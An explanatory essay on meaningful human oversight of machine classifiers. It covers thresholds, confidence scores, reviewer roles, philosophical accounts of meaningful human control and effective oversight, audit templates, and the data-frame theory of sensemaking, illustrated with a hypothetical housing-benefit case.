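# Meaningful human oversight of machine classifiers

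## Classifiers, labels and what a reviewer can do with them

A classifier is a model that assigns a case, such as an email, a scan, a social media post or a claim for benefits, to one or more categories. The categories can be as plain as "spam" and "not spam". Organisations use classifiers to detect fraud, moderate content and decide which patients need attention first. Many promise that a person, the reviewer, checks the result. The reviewer sees the category the model has assigned and may accept or change it.

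Some reviewers weigh the case and reach their own view, while others just sign off. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the reviewer receives, because it is the result of several choices that other people made earlier.

### Score, threshold and label

Most classifiers produce a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a case belongs to a given category. A separate rule then turns the score into a label, the category assigned to that case. The rule is usually a threshold, and only cases that score above it get the label. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, a spam filter scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if the threshold is 0.95, even though the emails and the model are the same.

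*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the widely used software library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem (what is the chance of rain tomorrow?) from the decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). The library's default threshold is 0.5, which its developers warn is a poor choice for most uses. Doctors who look for tumours would rather order some needless tests than miss a cancer, so they want a threshold well below 0.5. In an insurance example on the same page, the best threshold is about 0.02. A label therefore reflects someone's view of which mistakes are worse, and a reviewer who sees only the label cannot tell how close the score was to the threshold.

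A hypothetical town pays a higher housing benefit to people who live on one income than to couples. Its classifier labels each application "single household" or "joint household". One applicant's file shows a second adult registered at her address and monthly transfers between the two of them. The classifier gives her application a score of 0.72 for "joint household". The town has set the threshold at 0.60, so she gets that label and the lower payment. With a threshold of 0.75, she would have received the higher payment on the same file.

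Suppose the scores are calibrated, meaning that 72 of every 100 applications with a score of 0.72 come from joint households. Then 28 of every 100 applicants with her score get the wrong label. A reviewer can't tell from the score alone whether she is one of them.

The two categories and their definitions make up the category scheme, and every label has to come from it. The town fixed the scheme before her application arrived, and the classifier outputs only these labels.

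### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

*Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021) describes a text classifier as a model that learns from a set of labelled documents and then predicts the label of a document it has not seen. The town would train one on several thousand old applications that caseworkers had decided. If those caseworkers habitually treated lodgers in a certain way, the model would tend to do the same, even if no one had written the habit down.

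A prompted language model needs no such examples, only an instruction, the text and the list of categories. The prompt in *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of classification, puts a letter in front of each category, describes the options as mutually exclusive and requires exactly one letter with no explanation. A text that fits none of the categories is still assigned one, unless the person who wrote the list included "none of these".

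Missing examples matter more when the category names leave more out. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 24 published language-research papers and replaced each paper's method with a model given only a question and the label definitions. The model did as well as the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original method had learned from the paper's own labelled data.

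The replacement scored lower on 34 test sets. On 18 of them, Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the shortfall mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name does not state. In one hate-speech dataset, the annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups and the supremacy of the poster's own group. The prompted model took the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. The diagnosis is somewhat uncertain, because a language model drafted the causes and an author checked them, and because writing the missing conventions into the questions raised scores by only 2.5 points. Still, a reviewer who disagrees with a label may be disagreeing with a convention she has never seen.

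### Which cases reach a person

Few organisations can have someone read every case, so many use scores to choose which ones people see. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a policy with two thresholds. Cases below the lower threshold or above the upper one are labelled automatically, and a reviewer sees the rest. If *p* is a calibrated score, the gain in accuracy from reviewing a case is min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the chance that the more probable label is wrong. This is 0.28 for the benefits applicant at 0.72 and 0.05 for an applicant at 0.95, so a town with a limited budget would review the cases nearest to 0.5. The derivation makes the strong assumption that the reviewer is never wrong.

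It also needs scores fine-grained enough to allow a cut-off at any point, and prompt-based language models often fail to supply them. A common practice is to ask the model how confident it is. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, when asked this on a set of film reviews, gave only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of predictions brought accuracy on the rest to 97.9%. Getting past 98% required setting aside 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports between 1 and 13 usable confidence levels across 25 pairings of a model with a dataset.

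Other methods give finer scores. One uses the probability that the model assigns to each word of its output, and the models that Šuppa and Kopčan tested return a probability for every option. But these numbers do not mean the same thing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats word probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging as separate signals, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. A reviewer who sees only "Confidence: 95%" on a screen cannot tell which signal it reports.

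Human reviewers can end up seeing only a small share of the cases a classifier handles. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of funded education research, used GPT-4 to sort 8,642 proposals into "theoretical", "practical", "balanced" and "unclear". A second GPT-4 pass with a stricter prompt settled 681 of the 961 unclear or low-confidence cases at a confidence of 0.80 or more. People reviewed the remaining 280, about 3% of all the proposals. Two reviewers initially agreed on 232 of these, and 28 still had no final label after the review.

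### Four responses to a label

The benefits application, with a score of 0.72, does reach a caseworker. Her options depend on what she finds in the file, so suppose there are several slightly different versions of it.

She may accept the label. The bank statements show a shared account from which both adults pay the rent, and "joint household" is right.

The reviewer may override a label, which means replacing it with another from the same scheme. For example, if an applicant's file contains a lodger's contract and the monthly transfers match the rent in it, she can change the label to "single household", and the applicant then gets the higher payment.

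A reviewer may withhold a label and escalate the case. For example, if nothing in an applicant's file explains certain transfers, she can pass the application to a colleague who can ask the applicant for documents. Someone must set up this escalation route beforehand. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, lists triggers, named parties and response times as the parts of such a route. Without them, the application remains undecided, which may be worse for the applicant than a wrong label.

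The caseworker may instead find that the scheme itself is at fault. The second adult is the applicant's former husband, who has kept his own flat but moved in for four months to nurse her after an operation. The household doesn't quite fit either as a couple or as a person living alone, so the caseworker proposes a third category, "temporary carer", with its own rule for payment. This is scheme revision, which means adding, splitting, merging or redefining categories.

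Scheme revision differs from accepting, overriding and withholding, which each concern one application and take the definitions as given. A new category changes what the existing labels mean, so it affects applications that the caseworker has never opened, including those that scored 0.95 and went through automatically. Somebody must decide whether to reopen them. The classifier cannot assign "temporary carer" until the town retrains it or rewrites the prompt. A new threshold would also change many labels at once, but it would not change what "joint household" means. A caseworker who can override labels usually has no authority to change the definitions.

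Review software tends to reflect that division of authority. *GAZE* (2025), a system for annotating video, lets reviewers accept a suggested action, adjust its extent or override it, and queue ambiguous items for a second look. None of these operations changes the list of things that the system flags. Reviewers in *EvoCowork* (2026), who check an automatic sorting of errors in office work, have slightly more freedom because they may record that there is no error or that the evidence does not settle the question. Repeated overrides can also support a case for revision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording such events, treats them as a possible sign of unclear thresholds or missing rules, though this helps only if someone reads the record.

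Nearly two thirds of the labeling faults found in one audit of scanned documents could not be fixed by choosing another label from the list. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven student volunteers check all 400,000 labels in a dataset with 16 categories, such as "letter", "invoice" and "budget". About 10.5% of the labels were faulty. For 3.84% of the documents, another category was correct, so a reviewer could fix the label with an override. But 5.17% fitted no category, and 1.49% fitted more than one where the format allows only one.

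Larson and Leach had to define the labels before they could count errors, because the makers of the dataset had published no definitions. Bank checks, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". In a first sample, they made up 8.8% of the "budget" documents and 3.8% of the "invoice" documents, so the new rule assigned checks to "budget". Every check labeled "invoice" therefore counted as an error.

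### Checkable and interpretive tasks

Some questions are checkable, meaning that an independent fact settles whether the label is right. For example, the register shows whether a second adult was registered at the applicant's address on 1 March. Two careful caseworkers may reasonably disagree, however, about whether two people who share some meals and some bills form one household, because that question is interpretive. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same line between recognising digits or objects, where one shared truth is a fair assumption, and judging sentiment or toxicity, where several readings may be coherent.

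They put the difference into a small piece of notation. With one shared truth, the label that a person gives to case *j* is the true label μ<sub>j</sub> plus some error. Where readings differ, the truth depends on the person *i* as well:

μ<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>

The term δ<sub>ij</sub> stands for a stable difference in how that person reads that case. One person can call the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another calls it harmless, and each can repeat that answer a week later without either having made a mistake.

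Chew and colleagues tried both definitions of error on one dataset. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels, then assessed all the labels and explanations again two months later. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error that other items had. That figure is partly a product of the method, since the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the annotations themselves. Still, changing the definition reversed the association, and ambiguous items had only 0.68 times the odds of an error when it meant a label that its own author later rejected.

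"Correcting an error" has a clear meaning only in a checkable task, where an override moves the label either towards the fact or away from it. In an interpretive task, an override may replace one defensible reading with another, and whether that is an improvement depends on whose reading should count. Labels in an interpretive task can still be errors, though. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reserves the word "error" for labels given for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse. A caseworker who mistook a lodger for a husband because she did not read the contract has made this kind of error, even if the definition of a household is open to interpretation.

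### Ratification and automation bias

Ratification is review in which the model's label stands whatever the case contains. *LAAF* similarly distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning. Whether a review is ratification depends on what the reviewer would have done with a different file. If the caseworker would have left "joint household" in place even with a lodger's contract in the file, she ratified the label, whether or not it was correct.

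A reviewer who agrees with every label is not necessarily just ratifying them, since the labels may all be right. A caseworker who reads fifty correctly labelled applications and one who clicks "accept" fifty times without reading them will leave identical records. The share of labels that reviewers override is therefore a weak measure of oversight when taken alone.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) rates how reversible the actions of AI agents are. Its reviewer, the coauthor Shaad Sufi, rated 148 software tools and withheld a rating on two for lack of evidence. For 139 of the 148, he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. He may well have considered each one, but the paper calls the result an assisted review and does not claim independent agreement.

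Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a caseworker overlooks an undeclared partner because the label was "single household". In a commission error, the person follows a system that is wrong, as when a caseworker cuts a landlady to the lower rate because the system labelled her and her lodger a "joint household".

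Automation bias can lead to ratification, but either can occur without the other. A biased reviewer may still catch the most glaring mistakes, and an unbiased one ratifies if she has ten seconds per file or if a supervisor reverses her overrides. The cause of ratification may lie in the person, in a task that gives her nothing to check the label against, or in the organisation around her. Laws that require "meaningful" human involvement have to deal with all three. What must be true of each for accepting a label to be a judgement?

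## What a reviewer needs in order to control a classification

A caseworker can have the right to change a label and still have no control over the result. Two accounts from philosophy and psychology describe what else she needs. The first, meaningful human control, grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons and applies to a whole system of people and machines. The second, a 2024 account of effective oversight, applies to the individual reviewer. They lead to the same conclusion in many cases, but not always about who is responsible when a review fails.

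### Meaningful human control

Once launched, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that these weapons would fail to tell civilians from combatants and that nobody could be held responsible for an unlawful killing. They also held that no machine should decide who lives or dies. The campaign group Article 36 turned these concerns into the principle that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Governments took an interest partly because people without technical knowledge can understand the idea, as Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*. It was less clear what the principle required. An early proposal by Horowitz and Scharre, which the slides of *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) summarise, required informed and conscious decisions,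 enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a philosophical basis. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which says people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may know that she should go out and help a person in the street but be unable to leave the house. She does not control her failure to help, because her phobia stops that reason from affecting what she does. The paper extends these requirements to processes that run partly through machines.

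Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. They define it by what would happen if things were different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a classifier that recognises wolves, it comes to two conditionals:

- If the animal were not a wolf, the system would not label it "wolf".
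- If the animal were a wolf, the system would label it "wolf".

Both have to hold across a wide range of situations. In one of their examples, a classifier learns to tell wolves from huskies in photos and gets new photos right, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would label a husky in the snow "wolf". High accuracy on familiar cases therefore does not prove tracking. Since few classifiers are perfect, someone must also decide how reliable the response has to be for its purpose.

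The system includes the people who work with the model. If a benefits classifier ignores lodgers' contracts, the system may still satisfy the tracking condition when a caseworker reads the contracts and corrects the label. A caseworker who would approve the label whatever the file contained adds nothing to tracking.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen in the town from the benefits example if the supplier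 knows that the model confuses lodgers with partners but regards every decision as the town's responsibility, while the caseworkers who sign the decisions believe that the model can recognise a lodger.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their account of meaningful human control to apply beyond weapons, but it is harder to apply to classification. One of their military examples is a system that reports whether children are present at a target, which can be checked. Labelling households partly requires interpretation, so someone must decide whose definition of a joint household to use before anyone can say whether the label would change "if the household were not joint".

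The account also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. They must be human reasons, but they may be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's. Kozlovski, in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, sees a critical gap in how the framework handles reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier work, which helps a little. Proximal reasons lie close to a single action, while distal reasons are the plans, values and institutional norms behind it. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every proximal reason to brake, merge or yield and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Likewise, the town's classifier may respond accurately to every bank transfer and still defeat the purpose of the higher benefit, which is to support people who live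 on one income.

### Four conditions for the individual reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do this reliably only if some available action would avert the risk (causal power), she can carry it out (self-control), she knows that it is needed (epistemic access) and she wants to do it (fitting intentions). They define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions, and so hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

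Causal power is the ability to have enough influence over the relevant part of the world. Suppose a caseworker reads a lodger's contract and changes "joint household" to "single household", but the payment software keeps using the model's original label. She knows about the fault and has reported it twice. She has everything else she needs for control, but her correction has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call ineffective controls like this one pseudo-options.

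Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. It sometimes requires cultural knowledge as well. For example, a university classifier might label a German applicant "below standard" because her average grade is 1.3. If the admissions officer doesn't know that 1.0 is the best grade in Germany, he will see nothing to correct, even though he has the whole application, is allowed to change the label and wants to be fair.

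A reviewer has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through. She can lose it through drugs, severe lack of sleep, or a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A content moderator may have accepted nine hundred correct "harmless" labels in a row when a threat appears. He would recognise it at once if he were paying attention, and he cares about getting it right, but his mind has drifted and he clicks "accept". Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that someone who loses self-control may lose causal power or epistemic access at the same time.

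Reviewers have fitting intentions for the role when they mean to reduce risk and give proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the necessary information, authority and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Someone who judged him by his number of overrides might think he was diligent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

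The conditions can also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had a choice. They also felt less knowledgeable. How knowledgeable they felt may differ from what they knew, but the finding suggests that a pseudo-option may weaken other conditions besides a reviewer's causal power.

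### Three caseworkers

Ines, Marek and Ruth each review the same application. The model has labelled it "joint household", although the second adult is a lodger with a contract.

Ines can override the label, but her screen shows only the applicant's name, the label and the score. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she has causal power but lacks epistemic access, so her review is ineffective. She is also not morally responsible for the mistake, because responsibility requires knowledge.

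Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree that Ines has no meaningful control, but on their account someone else may have it. If the model usually responds correctly to contracts, and an analyst at the town hall understands it and answers for its results, the system may still meet both conditions. The analyst then has the control, and Ines's review adds none. She may still carry some responsibility for taking the post, because on this account operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks the plane before take-off. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible.

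Marek sees the file and knows that the label is wrong, but his manager marks him down for every override, so he leaves it. His case is harder for Sterz and colleagues. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and Marek's override is a real option because it would work. They also observe that reviewers may not override a label if they fear having to justify it, which they treat as a problem of unfitting intentions. If that is Marek's problem, he is ineffective but fully responsible, which seems harsh when his manager created the incentive. He might not be fully responsible if his manager had threatened to dismiss him, because Sterz and colleagues understand self-control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, and Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that excuse people. But there is no agreed point between a bad mark and the loss of a job at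 which a penalty becomes coercion.

The concept of meaningful human control draws attention to the manager's role. Marek recognises the reason to change the label, but the label does not change in response. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case in which a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. They cite the view that responsibility traces back to the captain because he made the threat. By the same reasoning, whoever set the penalty is at least partly responsible for Marek's label.

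An awkward consequence is that the system is under meaningful human control even if the manager knows that the model mislabels lodgers and likes it that way because it saves money. The system tracks her reasons, and she understands what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result for a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. A system can be under meaningful human control and still be bad, though the wrong it does is then attributable to someone.

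*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates the theory into properties that engineers can design for. One that fits Marek better is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. Its example is a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the system's recommendations, so she has authority without exercising the ability that should go with it. Marek has the ability, but the penalty leaves him with less authority than his job title implies.

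Ruth sees the file and can override the label without penalty. She reads the contract and confirms the label because she believes that any two adults at one address form a joint household. The model has learned the same rule from old decisions, but the town's regulations exclude lodgers from joint households.

Ruth is not ratifying the label, because she would have changed it if the file had shown only one adult. But on Sterz and colleagues' account, she lacks epistemic access, which can include knowledge of the relevant norms, so her good intentions do not make her effective.

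Whether the label is under meaningful human control depends on whose reasons count. The label tracks Ruth's reasons, but not those of the people who wrote the regulations. Baum and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp that a system should track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, rather than whatever moves the person in charge. On this view, Ruth's agreement with the model does not establish control, because both are responding to the wrong considerations.

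Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also require people and AI systems to have "appropriate and mutually compatible" representations of the task. In their hiring example, the meaning of "competence" needs to be aligned among employers, the AI system and job seekers. Ruth's idea of a household is compatible with the model's, but the applicant's is probably different. Including the applicant would expose this disagreement, which Ruth cannot see. If the regulations didn't cover lodgers, though, we couldn't use either account to judge Ruth mistaken without first settling who gets to define a household.

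### Can anyone audit these conditions?

An auditor applying these requirements has to interpret words such as "sufficient", "relevant" and "fitting". Two auditors could watch the same caseworker for a day and disagree about whether she knows enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and short on design guidance. Sterz and colleagues say their own conditions are deliberately vague because needs differ between settings. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for an admissions tool it may be enough that a reviewer can disregard the output. But they also list vagueness as a limitation and leave open how effective oversight has to be.

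*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives organisations a template for recording what their oversight relies on, rather than setting one standard for every case. Each organisation records the model's known failures, who monitors it, what they can see, what they may do and when they should do it. An auditor can then compare the record with what happens.

The framework also breaks the broad conditions into smaller questions. Some are about information: whether it is available to the reviewer, whether she can detect it and whether she interprets it correctly. Ines's problem is availability, the moderator's is detection and the admissions officer's is interpretation. For interventions, the questions are whether the reviewer is able and willing to act and whether the action is feasible, given the time and money it would take and any damage to reputation. Marek's bad marks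 would belong under interventions.

A reviewer who handles single cases will miss some faults. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for a professor. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them affect students who need supervision. To catch such faults, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight covers individual outputs, systemic oversight covers patterns and can lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

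In their hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore has a tool that warns her about bad audio and transcription errors, and she may ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician watches for shifts in scores between groups and can stop the scoring altogether. Compliance officers judge whether a reported pattern amounts to unfairness. Filling in the template also revealed a risk that the division of responsibility between two designated overseers would become unclear.

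The record makes it much easier to check whether the manager has the tool and the authority she is supposed to have. It helps less with the decision to intervene, because the completed template leaves that to the overseers' training, duties and discretion, and gives no error rate at which the manager must set the score aside. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is hard to test and that oversight can end up symbolic. They tried the template in four fields, which shows that people can use it, but not whether it reduces harm, their own measure of effectiveness.

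Tracking can be tested more directly. An auditor could add a lodger's contract to a copy of an application and see whether the final label changes, without defining "sufficient" knowledge. Researchers have also begun to measure control in other fields. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines behavioural data with questionnaires to assess drivers of partially automated cars. Both are useful because a driver, like a caseworker, may feel in control without being so.

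### How much of the model must a reviewer understand?

Researchers disagree about how much epistemic access to the model itself a reviewer needs. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to scientific research and holds that tracing fails if one cannot understand, by the standards of the discipline, how the behaviour in question unfolds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, requires less. Reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to intervene and a way to change the result, but nobody has to understand every internal computation.

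Sterz and colleagues are closer to the less demanding view, since they require only enough knowledge to achieve the aims of oversight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are also closer to it, since they require only one person in the chain to understand the system's capabilities and effects.

The example of the husky in the snow partly supports them. A reviewer who knows dogs can correct the label from the photo without knowing anything about the model's parameters. If she also knows that the model relies on snow, she knows which photos to check most carefully. But someone has to discover that reliance first, either by examining what the model responds to or by testing it on huskies in winter, and a reviewer working through a queue of photos may never get the chance. That investigation belongs to the systemic layer, and it helps her only if someone tells her the results.

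Access to the case also helps little when the case does not contain the answer. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' hiring scenario, a system infers traits such as conscientiousness from facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and gives the employer scores without explanation. A manager can watch the video herself, but it won't show her whether the applicant will be conscientious at work, so she has little basis for accepting or overriding the score. She needs to know which inputs the system uses and whether they have any established connection with the trait. Similarly, Sterz and colleagues point out that the list of oversight measures in the EU's AI Act covers the interpretation of outputs but does not mention inputs.

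A comparison of past scores with later performance could show whether the system works, and a manager could understand the result without knowledge of the model's internals or training in machine learning. On-screen explanations of individual outputs are another option, though Gaube and colleagues caution that they do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

The more a reviewer's justification rests on the model, the more she must understand about it. A caseworker who decides on "single household" can point to the lodger's contract, regardless of how the classifier reached its result. But if her only reason for "joint household" is a score of 0.72, she cannot explain the decision to the applicant unless she, or someone she can ask, knows what the score is based on and how often it is wrong for people with lodgers. In science, a model's output may itself be the evidence for a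 claim, which makes a stricter standard of understanding easier to defend.

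## How people interpret a case: the data-frame theory of sensemaking

A lodger's contract helps a caseworker only if she notices it and sees how it relates to the label. Whether she does depends partly on what she already believes about the case. Psychologists call the effort to understand a situation "sensemaking", and the data-frame theory is one of the best-known accounts of it. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the theory from 2001 onwards, largely in research for the US Army. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) offered it as a general theory that might also be useful for intelligent systems. Klein and three other colleagues published a longer chapter on it in 2007.

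### Data, frames and anchors

A frame is the story, map or hypothesis that organises a person's observations and guides her search for more. Data are the observations she picks out of a situation with the help of a frame. These definitions are deliberately circular. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, a short summary on his website, describes how people fit data into a frame while also fitting a frame around the data. Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, contrast this with theories in which people take in information, then draw inferences, then predict what comes next. They argue that people use only the information they recognise as relevant, so interpretation begins earlier than those theories assume.

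Three people may watch the same house fire and notice different things. The fire commander looks at the fire's intensity because she has to judge the danger to her crew. An arson investigator looks at the colour of the smoke for signs of an accelerant, and an insurance agent looks at the extent of the damage. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* (Attfield, Fields and Baber) takes this example from the 2007 chapter.

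Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an article for business readers, quotes an example from a military exercise in the desert. A young sergeant saw an enemy tank take cover and reported one tank. A brigadier general saw the same tank but knew that tanks rarely operate alone, so he looked where a second one would probably be. He found it and kept looking until he had located a company and its camouflaged supply post.

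According to *FOCUS*, the final report on the Army research (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), the first one or two key observations serve as anchors that bring a frame to mind. The frame then guides the search for more information. People use three or four anchors at most.

One officer's attempts to explain a helicopter collision, which Commoncog also quotes, show how anchors work. At first he knew only that it had happened at night, so he suspected the pilots' night-vision goggles. When he heard about bad weather, he blamed the clouds. Then he learned that one helicopter had been carrying a heavy load in a sling, and he built a third explanation around that. It still didn't explain why the least agile aircraft was flying at the back. The answer was that the wind had shifted, and the crews had switched to a route with a U-turn they had never rehearsed.

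The officer stopped there because everything fitted. In *Klein et al*, a set of notes on the 2007 chapter, Matuschak records the general rule that people stop when the frame explains the key data and no important part of it remains unclear. But a wrong frame can also fit everything a person has noticed so far, and then she stops too early.

### The six activities

According to the theory, people elaborate, question, preserve and compare frames, seek new ones, and reframe. Sieck and colleagues collected an account of a 2002 incident in Afghanistan that includes all six activities, although they did not classify its stages this way.

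An American major learned that a provincial governor had been seen with adversaries of the United States. Most of the major's colleagues concluded that the governor was hostile. The major thought the governor was naive and did not realise how the meetings looked. Hardly anyone considered that the governor might be trying to improve relations between local factions.

At first, the Major elaborated his frame by adding facts and filling gaps. The governor had no military background, supported the current government and had no known ties to American adversaries in the past ten years. All this was consistent with the governor being a naive civilian.

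In July, a second report of a meeting arrived, and then the governor left town for two or three weeks. These facts did not fit the Major's frame well, so he began to question it. For a time he compared two frames, asking himself whether the governor was naive or hostile after all.

In August, the Major preserved his original frame. He learned that the governor had been away for good reasons and had made long trips before. The governor also told a junior officer from another unit that he would keep meeting everyone with a stake in the region. This was close to the true explanation, and the Major considered it, but he gave the officer's conclusions little weight because the officer was junior.

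Later that month, the Major and a senior officer went to ask the governor why he held these meetings. This was seeking a frame, a deliberate search for information to build a better explanation. The governor listed everyone he had been meeting except the adversaries. The two officers took the omission as a tactful sign that he understood their concern, and the senior officer believed the governor was trying to improve relations. The Major now agreed. He had reframed, which means he had replaced his explanation and now saw the earlier meetings differently.

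Someone who thought the governor was hostile could have read the same omission as concealment. The Major also accepted from a senior officer roughly what he had discounted from a junior one. People do not go through the activities in a fixed order, and they may never get beyond the first.

### Explaining away contrary evidence

To preserve a frame, a person often has to argue that a contrary fact does not count. Sieck and colleagues call such arguments knowledge shields. Phillips and Battaglia describe a trainee pilot, Joe, who used several on a solo flight over Ohio. The first town on his route looked too large, but he supposed it had grown since his map was made. The first runway was 20 or 30 degrees off the direction on the map, which did not bother him. Another town looked wrong, and then he passed a runway more than 45 degrees off.

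Joe now suspected that he was lost, but his instruments showed him on course. He noticed trees where the map showed flat land, which he knew farmers in Ohio had cleared. He still wasn't sure until he reached the Ohio River, where the unmistakable bends and factory chimneys convinced him that he was 30 to 40 miles too far east. His directional gyroscope was off by about 20 degrees.

Each of Joe's excuses was reasonable when he made it. Maps do go out of date, and a pilot can't abandon his flight plan at every odd landmark. Preserving a frame is the right choice when the contrary data are wrong. Joe's mistake was to judge each discrepancy separately and against a frame that depended on the one faulty instrument.

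People's goals also affect how they interpret an odd result. Sieck and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Kevin Dunbar gave people a simulated laboratory and the same mistaken hypothesis about gene control that the biologists who first worked on the problem had started with. Those who set out to explain the results that didn't fit usually found the real mechanism, while none of those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis did.

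The 2007 chapter treats confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, as the ordinary use of a frame, which need not be a bias. In a passage that Commoncog quotes, Klein and his co-authors discuss intelligence analysts who happened to start with misleading articles, and whose analyses often went wrong because those articles influenced their later searches. If the analysts were using frames in the ordinary way, they needed a rival frame rather than advice to keep an open mind for longer, since it is hard to look for evidence against an explanation without some idea of what else could be true.

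### What the experiments found

The participants in the Army project's first study were six experts and six novices in information operations, the military specialty of influencing what people believe and decide. They worked through scenarios based on peacekeeping in Bosnia. Each consisted of 11 to 17 situation reports, which they read one at a time while commenting on what was going on. In one scenario, a neglected sewage problem in a refugee camp leads to cholera, and refugees carry the disease to a second camp. The researchers added irrelevant messages to make the story harder to recognize.

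Experts and novices reasoned in similar ways. Both inferred causes and effects and tried to connect the messages, even the irrelevant ones. But the experts had richer mental models of what causes what in such situations, so they found more connections. They also questioned the quality of the data more often. Novices tended to take messages at face value and were more likely to dismiss important ones as noise.

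Sieck and colleagues later recoded the comments of five experts and six novices. In their sensemaking, both groups mostly elaborated a frame. Questioning made up 32% of the experts' sensemaking statements and 37% of the novices', a difference that was not significant. The experts may therefore have doubted the messages more without questioning their own frames more. However, the "questioning" category also included admissions of not understanding, so it probably mixed confusion with criticism.

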